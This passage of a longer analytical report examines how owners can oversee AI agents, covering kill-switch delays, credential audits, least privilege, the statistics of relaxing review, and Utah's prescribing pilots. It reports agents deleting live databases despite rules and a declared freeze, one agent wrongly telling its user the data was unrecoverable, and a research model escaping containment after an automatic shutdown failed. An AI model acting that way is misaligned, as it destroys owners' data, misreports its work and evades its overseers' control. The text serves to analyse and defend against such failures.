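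*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains why OpenAI's Control Room may not halt a job immediately. A monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. When the job next requests output from a model, the software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. To save time, computers keep a temporary copy of these permissions, which can be up to 35 seconds out of date. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay and eventually make the halt immediate.

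Whether 35 seconds is fast depends on the harm. It means the following for the cases described so far:

| Harm | What happens in 35 seconds |
|---|---|
| Catalogue errors that double every hour | They grow by less than 1 percent |
| Reactor warming by 2°C a minute | It warms by about 1.2°C |
| Knight Capital's trading losses | The firm loses about $6 million |
| Trading loss that doubles every five seconds | It becomes 128 times as large |
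| Spain's grid after the Badajoz plants disconnected | The grid has already collapsed, after eight seconds |

For the loss that doubles every five seconds, an owner who can't survive losing $1 million has 50 seconds to stop it. If halting takes 35 seconds, the decision to halt has to come in the first 15, when the loss is only about $8,000 and looks like an ordinary bad trade. Only an automatic trigger could act that early, and a cap on the running total would be simpler and faster than any kill switch.

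The 35 seconds also does not include the time it takes to notice the problem and decide. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model found a gap in its restricted environment and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually.

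OpenAI has since addressed both delays. According to SecurityWeek, staff who receive a high-priority alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule is right to require proof for continuing rather than for pausing, although half an hour is more than 50 times as long as the halt itself. The monitoring system can also pause serious cases without waiting for a person. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models, which is a considerable amount to use for a faster decision.

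Control Room is also designed to handle the kind of failure that happened in September. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until it works again. Engineers call this failing closed. It suits research, where a false trip wastes expensive computing time but endangers nobody. A hospital whose agents schedule operations would need a different arrangement, because a fault in the kill switch would stop all the agents at once.

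Cutting off the model's output to a job doesn't undo what the job has already done. A message sent outside the organization can't be taken back, and a program the agent started on another computer may keep running without the model. To prevent those harms, the limit has to be in place before the agent acts, by restricting what it can reach.

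## Finding and removing authority the agent was not meant to have

Owners can restrict only the access they know about. An agent may be able to use credentials that its owner has forgotten, or that allow far more than anyone expected. On 24 April 2026, a programming agent found such a credential and used it to delete the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses.

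### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. By his account:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing.
2. It met a credential that didn't match, and chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
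3. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program give commands to an online service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses. Without his knowing it, the token also allowed every other operation, including deleting live data.
5. The agent sent one command, and Railway deleted the volume that held the live data, along with the backups stored in it.

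The deletion took nine seconds. According to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*, Crane was monitoring the agent but could do nothing. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

Crane says that Cursor's standing instructions and his own project rules both prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked. When he asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This explanation, which news reports called a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match its internal state. The command and the token's permissions are better evidence, and Railway confirms both.

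Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gave Railway's side soon afterwards.

| | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every token had full power | Narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account |
| Deletion | One command, with no confirmation | The same, although the dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion |
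| Backups | In the same volume, and lost with it | Separate off-site copies survived |
| Data | The latest usable backup was three months old | Railway recovered everything |

The accounts disagree about the data mostly because Crane wrote before the recovery. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data that weekend, in about an hour. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, still records the loss but not the recovery.

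Each side has a point about the token. Customers could limit a Railway token to one project or environment, which would have protected the live data. But none of the three kinds of token Abdelwahab lists is limited to one kind of operation, such as changing web addresses. He also conceded that the easiest route had produced "a token with more access than the work required".

Railway knew that deletion through its API had no delay. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an exchange on the company's help forum, an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that such deletion was immediate and permanent. PocketOS therefore recovered its data from copies that Railway had not promised to use, and an owner shouldn't count on that.

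Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API, but the delay protects only against deleting a volume. An agent with an ordinary database password may still be able to empty the database while leaving the volume in place. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data from inside a database asked for the same help as PocketOS and was told that the two situations were very different.

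### A freeze that existed only in words

Nine months earlier, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it. Fortune reported in July 2025 that he had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system should change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

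The freeze was an instruction, and the agent still had permission to change the database. An instruction makes a forbidden action less likely but not impossible. If an agent follows a rule 99.9 percent of the time and has 1,000 opportunities to break it, the chance of at least one breach is 63 percent. Lemkin's freeze would have held if the database had rejected all changes until he lifted it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent should never have been able to delete live data while working in development, and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

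Better models have not ended such accidents. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a Russian security news report, says that in July the newer Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season. A more capable model may make fewer such mistakes, but each one can still do as much damage.

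### Defaults, combinations and handovers

Some of an agent's freedom comes from default settings that its owner never chose. HiveMQ sells software that connects industrial machines, and its customers can build agents that act on the machines' data. According to HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a new agent carries out every action immediately, without approval, unless the owner changes the setting. If the owner does require approval and nobody answers a request, the agent goes ahead after five minutes by default.

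HiveMQ advises owners to require approval for high-impact actions and to cancel those actions if nobody responds. But an owner who switches on approval and leaves the other settings alone could easily assume, mistakenly, that unanswered actions will be cancelled. In HiveMQ's example, an emergency stop of a production line waits up to ten minutes for approval and is cancelled if nobody answers. That is the wrong default if the line is damaging itself, although a needless stop could also be expensive. These defaults affect the agent's autonomy rather than its authority, but they matter here because an agent that never asks for approval can use excess authority before anyone discovers it.

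Excess authority can also come from combining permissions that are each reasonable. One example is the agent that copied invoice rows into an ordinary-looking file, then asked to email it to an approved auditor. Another would be an agent that is allowed to read customer records and update a public web page. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 pairs, and few owners will consider every one. They can start with the pairs in which one permission lets the agent read something secret and the other lets it send something out.

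Agents can also gain authority by passing tasks to other agents. An agent without permission to delete files may be able to ask an agent with that permission to delete them. The first agent's authority then includes whatever the second will do on request, even if the first has few permissions of its own.

Written restrictions can also be lost as agents hand a task from one to the next. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of orders a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They warn that in a long chain of agents, each may pass on a request that has drifted from what the person wanted, as long as it doesn't break an obvious rule. If each handover preserves the instruction "use test data only" 95 percent of the time, the instruction will remain after five handovers about 77 percent of the time.

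### When the supervisor stops checking

An agent can gain power over decisions even if nobody changes its permissions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), an economics paper about managers and their staff, explains how by distinguishing formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who knows enough to make the decision.

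In their model, a principal has the right to choose among several projects, and an agent can advise. Some of the projects are so bad that choosing without information would be worse than doing nothing. The principal learns enough to choose with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal picks the project they prefer. If only the agent is informed, the agent recommends a project and the principal accepts it, because that is better than doing nothing. The agent therefore decides with probability:

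real authority = (1 − E) × e

Suppose e is 0.9. If the principal is informed 80 percent of the time (E = 0.8), the agent controls 18 percent of decisions. If the principal becomes busy and E falls to 0.1, the agent controls 81 percent. The principal still signs every decision, so an organisation chart would not show the change.

The model also explains why a principal might check less as the agent improves. Let B be the value to the principal of their own best choice, and αB the value of the agent's recommendation. An uninformed principal gets αB only if the agent is informed, which is worth eαB on average. Being informed therefore adds:

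B − eαB = B(1 − eα)

If B is $100 and α is 0.9, this comes to $55 when e is 0.5 but only $19 when e is 0.9. If becoming informed with probability E costs the principal 50E² dollars, the best E is 1 − eα, which falls from 0.55 to 0.19 as the agent improves. The agent's real authority rises from about 23 percent to 73 percent, even though the principal chooses the best E each time. Some of the reviewers who approved more of their agents' code over time may have been making a similar calculation rather than tiring of the work.

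The theory describes a supervisor at an approval gate fairly well. Someone who approves a request without understanding it has formal authority over the action but no real authority. The fit is worse in other ways:

- **Knowledge:** In the model, an informed agent knows what each project is worth. The PocketOS agent acted on a guess, and a supervisor who accepts a confident guess may do worse than one who does nothing.
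- **Motives:** Aghion and Tirole's agents work harder to find good projects when they expect to get their way, which is a reason for a manager to delegate. A language model doesn't obviously respond to that incentive. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents have no hidden agenda, but note that a badly specified objective can cause similar trouble.
- **Requests:** In the model, the agent has to make a recommendation. The PocketOS agent sent its command straight to Railway, so even a perfectly informed supervisor would have had nothing to refuse.

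An owner therefore has to consider two kinds of authority. The first is over actions that a reviewer sees but doesn't understand, and planted errors can help measure it. The second is over actions that never reach a reviewer, which the owner can find only by examining what the agent can do.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued that every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. This principle of least privilege limits the damage from both accidents and attacks, because it works regardless of why a program misbehaves. They also recommended starting with no access, so that someone has to grant each permission deliberately. Excess permissions are harder to notice than missing ones, because a program with too much access still works normally, while one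 with too little fails at part of its job.

*LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, by the security community OWASP, applies least privilege to language models and divides the causes of excessive agency into three. Excessive functionality means the agent has tools it doesn't need, such as a document reader that can also delete documents, or a plug-in that developers tried and abandoned but never removed. Excessive permissions means the agent has too much access to other systems, such as a login that can change a database when the agent only has to read it. Excessive autonomy means the agent takes high-impact actions without confirmation. OWASP wants the receiving system to check every request, instead of letting the model judge what it may do. Logs and rate limits, according to OWASP, can reduce the damage but don't remove the cause.

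In September, OWASP (2026) published a new ranking of risks to applications built on language models, which it tested against thousands of real incidents. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Michael Bargury, whose security company Zenity supports the project, said in OWASP's announcement that experts' judgement and the incident record agreed most clearly on this risk.

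Least privilege is harder to apply when a program serves someone other than the person who gave it its permissions. Norm Hardy described the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A computing company let its customers use a compiler that had permission to write in a protected directory, where it kept statistics about its use. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file.

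The customer did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it could not distinguish its permissions by who had granted them. Hardy proposed that each request carry its own permission. The compiler would then write the customer's output using only the customer's permissions, so the attempt to write to that file would fail.

OWASP describes an assistant that summarises a user's email but whose mail tool can also send messages. Hidden instructions in an attacker's email cause the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. A mail tool that can only read messages, or a login with read-only access, would prevent this. OWASP also suggests making the user press "send" on every message, but this is weaker because it relies on the user reading what the agent wrote.

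The PocketOS agent used a permission that Crane had created for another purpose. Nobody tricked it, so it wasn't a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, but Hardy's remedy would probably have helped. Railway's token worked for anyone who held it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes credentials that name both the human owner and the one agent allowed to use them. They expire on a set date, and the owner can cancel them earlier. An agent that found another agent's credential in a file couldn't use it, as long as the receiving system checked the name.

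### Permissions that shrink when an agent passes them on

Tomašev and colleagues propose "privilege attenuation", in which an agent that delegates part of its task passes on only the permissions that part requires. If the first agent can read and edit 100 customer records, it might let a second agent read ten of them. The second could then let a third read two, but couldn't let it edit any. No agent in the chain can do more than the one before it, so a fault at the end stays small. These limits are more reliable than written instructions, which can get lost at any handover, because an agent can't pass on a permission it never received.

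This rule applies to each chain separately, so the owner still has to check what the chains can do in combination. If one agent passes customer records down one branch and permission to send email down another, neither branch has much power alone, but together they could leak the records if their agents can talk to each other.

Deciding which permissions to pass on is also difficult. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that permissions fixed in advance are not enough for agents that start actions themselves and delegate tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. For critical systems, they propose granting permissions only when a task needs them and removing them when it ends, with human approval where appropriate. They also suggest limiting which permissions an agent may grant, because an agent can be competent to use a permission without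 being able to judge who else should have it.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes translating permissions written in ordinary language into access rules that computers can enforce and people can audit. This would help an owner who knows what the agent should do but not how to configure a database. The translation may be wrong, so someone should test that the rules block a forbidden action before relying on them.

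### An audit of what the agent can do

An owner can find excess authority in five steps.

1. **List every credential within reach.** Log in as the agent and search its files, settings, saved browser sessions and old scripts. Include other agents and programs that act on its requests. The list of credentials that someone deliberately gave the agent is too short, as the token at PocketOS showed.
2. **List what each one allows.** Don't rely on its name or purpose. Crane could have created an empty volume and tried to delete it with the web-address token.
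3. **Calculate the largest loss possible in one minute.** Few people can notice and stop an agent in less time than that.
4. **Compare that loss with what you intended.** Ask the person who deployed the agent to write down the largest loss they meant to allow, before they see the calculation.
5. **Cut, expire or split the credential.** Remove powers the agent doesn't need, end those it needs only for a while, and divide those that are too dangerous together.

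For the third step, let h be the largest loss from one command, n the number of commands the agent can send in a minute, and V the value of everything the credential can reach. The largest loss in a minute is then:

L = min(V, n × h)

The figures below are for an imaginary software company whose agent should only write and test code, then help to release it.

| Credential within reach | Intended use | Largest loss intended | Largest loss in one minute | Remedy |
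|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-address token in an old file | None by the agent | $0 | $2 million, for live data and backups | Cut it from the agent's machine |
| Payment key | Look up payments | $0 | $120,000, from 600 refunds of $200 | Cut it to read-only |
| Administrator key | Move to new servers, finished in March | $0 | $3 million | Expire it |
| Release key | Publish new code | $5,000 | $200,000 | Split it, so that the agent prepares a release and a person publishes it |
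| Test database password | Run tests | $500 | $500 | Keep it |

Of the four problems, only the release key involves a real trade-off. The agent doesn't need the other excess powers, so the owner can remove them with almost no downside and without estimating how likely a mistake is. V should include any backup that the same credential can delete, which is a good reason to use separate credentials for live data and its backups.

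Setting keys to expire limits how long the agent can use any permission the audit missed. If a task takes two hours, a key that lasts a year is usable for 4,380 times as long as necessary, and a key that lasts a day for 12 times as long. The owner should repeat the audit whenever the agent gets a new tool, since even a read-only tool can be dangerous when combined with something the agent already has.

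### What tighter permissions cost

Agents with narrow permissions will sometimes stall. If a task needs 20 permissions and each has an independent 98 percent chance of having been granted, about a third of such tasks will stop because at least one is missing. Someone then has to find out which permission is missing before the work can continue.

An agent that stalls can be dangerous if it can still reach a broader credential. The PocketOS agent began its search because a credential didn't work, and some of the agents in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected used a second tool when the first couldn't delete a file. Narrowing one permission while leaving a broader credential in a nearby file may therefore encourage the agent to find it. It is safer to remove broader credentials before narrowing permissions, and to give the agent an explicit way to stop and ask for more access.

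After an agent's access is narrowed, a developer whom it interrupts six times in a morning to ask for more will be tempted to grant everything, and a broad token is often the easiest one to create. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that protection must be easy to use, or people won't apply it correctly. A service can help by offering the narrowest token first. The owner can set any extra permission to expire at the end of the day, so that a hurried decision doesn't become permanent. If the agent needs the same permission every week, the owner can add it to the agent's regular permissions.

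Narrow credentials also take work to manage. Ten agents that each use 12 services in three environments would need 360 narrow credentials, compared with ten broad ones. Software can issue and renew them automatically, but it must be able to create any credential, so it becomes the most important thing to protect.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent's credentials should automatically stop working all along the chain if its behaviour looks suspicious or its reputation suddenly falls. This could contain a real failure quickly, but a false alarm could stop dozens of agents in the middle of their work. Any agent that might have made only one of two offsetting trades should therefore keep permission to reduce its exposure.

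The audit can't remove a dangerous power that the agent needs for its job. An agent that manages storage, for example, has to be able to delete volumes. Railway's 48-hour delay suits this case because it makes mistaken deletions reversible while letting the agent keep its authority. The delay also has drawbacks. The company must store unwanted data for two more days, and a customer who urgently needs to erase leaked personal information has to wait or find another way. The delay gives no protection if the agent can also cancel it.

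## Deciding when a good record justifies less review

Even without excess authority, an agent has some dangerous powers that it needs for its job. A clean record of using them proves less than most people expect, especially about rare and serious mistakes. Yet after months without a mistake, reviewing their use starts to look like a waste of money, and the Singapore consensus would relax approvals for an agent that has shown itself reliable.

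### The rule of three

Suppose an agent makes a mistake with probability p on each action, independently of the others. The chance of n actions in a row without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

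p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, an owner who has seen 100 actions without a mistake can be 95 percent confident that the agent's error rate is below 3 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 actions without a mistake, or about 474,000 with one mistake. An agent has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing this test. One whose error rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 has only a 5 percent chance of completing 300,000 actions without a mistake.

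How small p has to be depends on the harm at stake. Under the review rule, if a mistake does harm H, a reviewer catches a share d of mistakes, and each review costs K in total, review stops paying when p falls below K/(dH). Combining this with the rule of three gives the clean record an owner needs:

n = 3dH/K

For the trading agent's small orders, where a mistake costs $500 and a review about $3, roughly 340 clean orders are enough to justify less review, and the agent could complete those within an hour. For requests to raise its own position limit, the owner needs a record of about 33,000 clean requests, as calculated earlier. At ten requests a week, that would take more than 60 years, and the agent's small orders can't count towards the total. The formula also compares only average costs, so an owner who could be bankrupted by one mistake needs an even longer record.

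### Why a clean record flatters an agent

The rule counts every action as a separate test, but many actions can fail for the same reason. If one faulty data feed would spoil every order on a given day, the day's 10,000 orders count as one test. An agent that trades for 30 days then has 300,000 orders on record but only 30 tests, and its owner can rule out only failure rates above about one day in ten.

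Those 30 days were probably calm, too. If markets are in turmoil on one day in 250, the record has an 89 percent chance of including no such day. The owner would have to wait about 750 trading days, or three years, to be 95 percent sure of seeing at least one.

Reviewers also miss errors, which makes a record look cleaner than it is. If they catch a share d of errors, the upper limit on the error rate becomes 3/(nd). If they catch 70 percent, it takes about 430,000 apparently clean actions to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. If they catch only 13.6 percent, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's hired testers refused, it takes 2.2 million. A clean record of any length can't rule out a kind of error that reviewers never recognise.

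The owner also learns little about cascades from a record built under approval. When a person approves each step, the first refusal stops a mistake before it can trigger another. The owner can use the record to estimate p, but not what the branching number would be without approval.

A new model version or tool casts doubt on the whole record. One version of Claude misread Hansen and Lee's recoloured trading signals every time, while the next version was unaffected. That update helped, but an owner can't know in advance whether a change will help or hurt. Discarding the record after every minor update would be too strict, because the agent would never build one up. A reasonable compromise is to rerun a large set of old cases on the new version and discard the record if the answers differ in ways that matter.

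### Evidence that doesn't take years

Deliberately testing an agent on rare conditions takes far fewer trials than waiting for them to occur in live use. Suppose one action in 1,000 involves a misleading news story. If the agent correctly handles 300 different misleading stories in tests, its error rate on such stories is probably below 1 percent. If so, they add less than 1 in 100,000 to its overall error rate. It would take about 300,000 live actions to encounter that many misleading stories. The estimate depends on knowing how common misleading stories are, and it doesn't cover any danger the owner forgot to test.

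Simulation can produce many more cases, including days of turmoil, and lets the agent's actions affect what happens next. But 300,000 runs of ten scenarios may provide little more evidence than ten tests, and a simulator can leave out the hardest case, as the Salem nuclear plant's simulator did.

Replaying a past crisis, such as the Flash Crash, can test an agent on events that the designers of a simulation might not have thought to include. Recorded prices don't respond to the agent's orders, however, so a replay tests its judgement but can't show whether it would have made the crash worse. A language model's training data may also include accounts of how the crisis ended. Changing the names, dates and price levels makes the model less likely to recognise it.

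The owner can also run the agent alongside people without giving it the power to act, and record what it would have done. The agent then faces real conditions, and its mistakes do no harm. But building a record this way takes as long as live operation, nothing reacts to the agent's proposals, and someone has to decide which was right when the agent and the person disagree.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

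In October 2026, Utah let an app from the company Nolla Health begin issuing new acne prescriptions under a plan that reduces review in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. To move to the next stage, the company has to meet targets that include 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The company also needs the state's written approval.

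If each patient counts as one independent decision and physicians recognise every error, the chance that at least one error appears is:

| True error rate | In the first 100 patients | In the first 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99 percent | Almost certain |
| 1 in 100 | 63 percent | 99 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 percent | 39 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 percent | 5 percent |

The early stages should therefore reveal a common fault, such as misreading one type of skin, but probably not a rare one. By the rule of three, 100 cases without an error rule out error rates above 3 percent, and 500 rule out rates above 0.6 percent.

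One hundred prescriptions are too few to measure agreement precisely. If physicians disagree with five of the first 100, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10 percent. Nolla Health reports more than 96 percent agreement in earlier cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). An app with a true rate of 96 percent would still miss the target by chance about one time in five. The other target hardly tests the app. If one patient in 10,000 had a serious reaction, there would probably be none among 500 patients.

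These thresholds are still reasonable for acne, because a mistake does little harm. The app serves only adults, doesn't treat severe acne, and chooses only from pre-approved treatments that patients put on their skin. The state has limited H instead of demanding proof that p is tiny.

In the last stage, the timing of the sample matters as much as its size. According to ABC News, the company plans to review a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update makes 5 percent of them wrong. A monthly sample of 100 would almost certainly include an error, but by the end of the month about 50 patients could have the wrong treatment. A weekly sample of 25 would have a 72 percent chance of including an error in the first week, after about 12 wrong prescriptions.

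Utah's earlier pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, involves more dangerous drugs, including blood thinners. Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires physicians to approve renewals for the first 250 patients and to review renewals for the next 1,000 after they are issued. Physicians then check 5 to 10 percent each month. The agreement covers 192 drugs, so the first two stages provide an average of six or seven patients per drug. Even if none of those renewals had errors, the record for a typical drug couldn't rule out an error rate of one in three. Doctronic also plans to use outcomes to train the AI further, so the system that later works with less review may differ from the one that was checked.

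In early results, physicians agreed with 91 percent of the AI's renewals, and agreement rose to 97 percent after a second physician's review, according to ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* (2026). Under the acne pilot's 95 percent target, this pilot would fail on the first figure and pass on the second, so a plan should specify beforehand whose judgement counts. Another reason for caution is that the reviewers in the first five months were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

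In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the renewals pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That addresses the concern about the first stage but not the later ones. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), Public Citizen objected more broadly that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Continuous review is also imperfect because reviewers tire, but an owner who samples has to accept whatever harm can happen between samples.

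### Adapting the stages to a fast system

An acne cream that irritates the skin does its damage over days. The patient can stop using it and message a physician, and no other patient's treatment changes. A trading agent could lose its owner's money before even a daily review took place, so reviewing its actions afterwards provides evidence about the agent but doesn't prevent the loss.

In a fast system, automatic limits have to provide the protection at every stage after the first. The owner can start with a low limit and raise it as the record grows. Turning the earlier formula around gives the largest harm per action that the record supports:

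H = nK/(3d)

If a review costs about $3 and catches 70 percent of mistakes, 1,000 clean orders justify skipping review of orders that could each cause up to about $1,500 in harm. With 10,000 clean orders, that limit rises to about $15,000. Because H includes the harm from anything an order might set off, the cap on the order itself should usually be much lower.

The stages should depend on the conditions the agent has operated in as well as the number of actions it has taken. Otherwise, an agent that places 10,000 orders a day could pass Utah's 500-case threshold in one quiet morning. An owner might require good results in 300 test cases involving false news, in replays of several crashes, and in a period of live trading that includes some volatile days.

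### How users come to trust agents

Most people who use agents don't follow a staged plan. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a 2026 study of its programming agent Claude Code and other uses of its models, found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share exceeds 40 percent by around 750 sessions. Users also interrupt more often as they gain experience. According to the notes on the study at jc-aiwiki, they interrupt about 5 percent of turns (the agent's work between two messages from the user) after ten sessions and about 9 percent once they are experienced.

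These figures could mean that users are growing careless. They give no evidence that people calculate an error rate before switching approval off. Even after 750 sessions without a disaster, a user can rule out only disaster rates above about one in 250 sessions. Users who interrupt 9 percent of turns also leave 91 percent alone, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

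Users may instead be sensibly moving from approving each action to watching the agent work. Claude Code users already approve nearly all of its permission requests, so they may lose little by giving up that step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* stresses that experienced users step in when something seems unusual, which careless users probably wouldn't do.

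The figures are consistent with either interpretation. People who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing, but once they switch approval off they have to interrupt it, so interruptions would rise even if they paid no more attention. Experienced users may also set harder tasks. Anthropic describes "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some users may simply be adjusting the default setting to suit their preferences (reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented.

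Watching is probably a sensible choice for edits that a programmer can reverse, but it offers little protection against a fast, irreversible action. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's live data in nine seconds. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. Bounds and reversibility reduce H, so an owner needs a shorter record.

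### When to bring full review back

Before relaxing review, an owner should decide which events will restore it, because after a long period without problems people will be tempted to explain a warning away.

| Event | Why the old record no longer applies | What has to happen before review relaxes again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version, tool, credential or set of instructions | The owner is now running a different system | The agent passes the old cases and new tests of whatever changed |
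| A serious error, or one that only a reviewer or limit stopped | The error rate may be higher than the owner thought | Someone finds the cause, and the agent builds a new record on that kind of action |
| Conditions more extreme than any in the record | Nobody has seen how the agent behaves in them | Conditions return to the range in the record, or the agent passes tests in the new range |
| Reviewers miss planted errors, or a log or alarm fails | Some of the clean actions may not have been clean | The owner repairs the checking and re-examines a sample of past actions |
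| Another owner's agent fails while using the same model | Both agents may share the fault | The agent passes a test that reproduces the failure |

In Utah, officials can change or cancel the renewals pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. Such a decision would come too late for a fast agent, so software should detect as many such failures as possible and immediately tighten the agent's limits.

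Reviewers also have to be able to resume full review when it is needed. They can't suddenly start approving 10,000 orders a day, so a trading agent should then reduce its orders to a number they can handle. Reviewing some live cases every week, even while the agent performs well, keeps them in practice.

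## Who answers for actions no person approved

When an owner relaxes review, most of the agent's actions go ahead without anyone's approval, and eventually one will cause harm. Some people argue that a person should still decide on serious actions, even if that person would catch no more mistakes than a machine, because otherwise nobody is answerable for the result. The review rule can't settle this because it counts only harms and costs.

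### The argument from responsibility

The argument has three premises:

1. If an action does serious harm, somebody should be answerable for it.
2. An agent can't be answerable.
3. A person is answerable for an action only if they decided on it.

If all three are true, a person has to decide on every action that could do serious harm. The best-known version of the underlying worry is the philosopher Andreas Matthias's, from 2004. He argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine can't predict what it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them, but there is nobody else to blame. He called this a responsibility gap.

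The first premise is sound if being answerable means explaining what happened and compensating the victims, but weaker if it means taking the blame, because people can cause harm without being at fault.

The second premise also looks sound. An agent has no money to pay compensation and no job to lose, and its explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, as the PocketOS agent's "confession" may have been. The June draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, suggested that firms adapt their personnel processes to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports that the final version, published in October, dropped the idea because agents don't reason like humans.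 Another good reason to drop it is that a firm can't discipline an agent in any way that matters to the agent.

The third premise is the weakest, because people can be answerable for actions they did not approve. A dog's owner, for example, may have to answer for its bite. Nobody approved Knight Capital's 4 million trades individually, but the SEC fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls. Knight's managers were answerable for the decision to trade without better ones.

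The conclusion is also hard to accept when waiting adds to the harm. In the earlier example, waiting to cancel orders in a falling market cost $50,000. A customer who lost savings during that delay would get little comfort from knowing who was supposed to approve the cancellation.

The argument for leaving a decision to people is strongest when the decision determines who suffers. If a grid operator has to cut off some customers to save the rest, people should choose whether to cut off a suburb or a factory. But they can rank the customers months beforehand, and a machine can then follow the ranking within seconds.

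### Blame without control

Approving an action doesn't always make someone fairly answerable for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human when a system fails, even if that person had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense. One of Elish's cases is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where a light on the control panel suggested that a valve had closed when it was still open.

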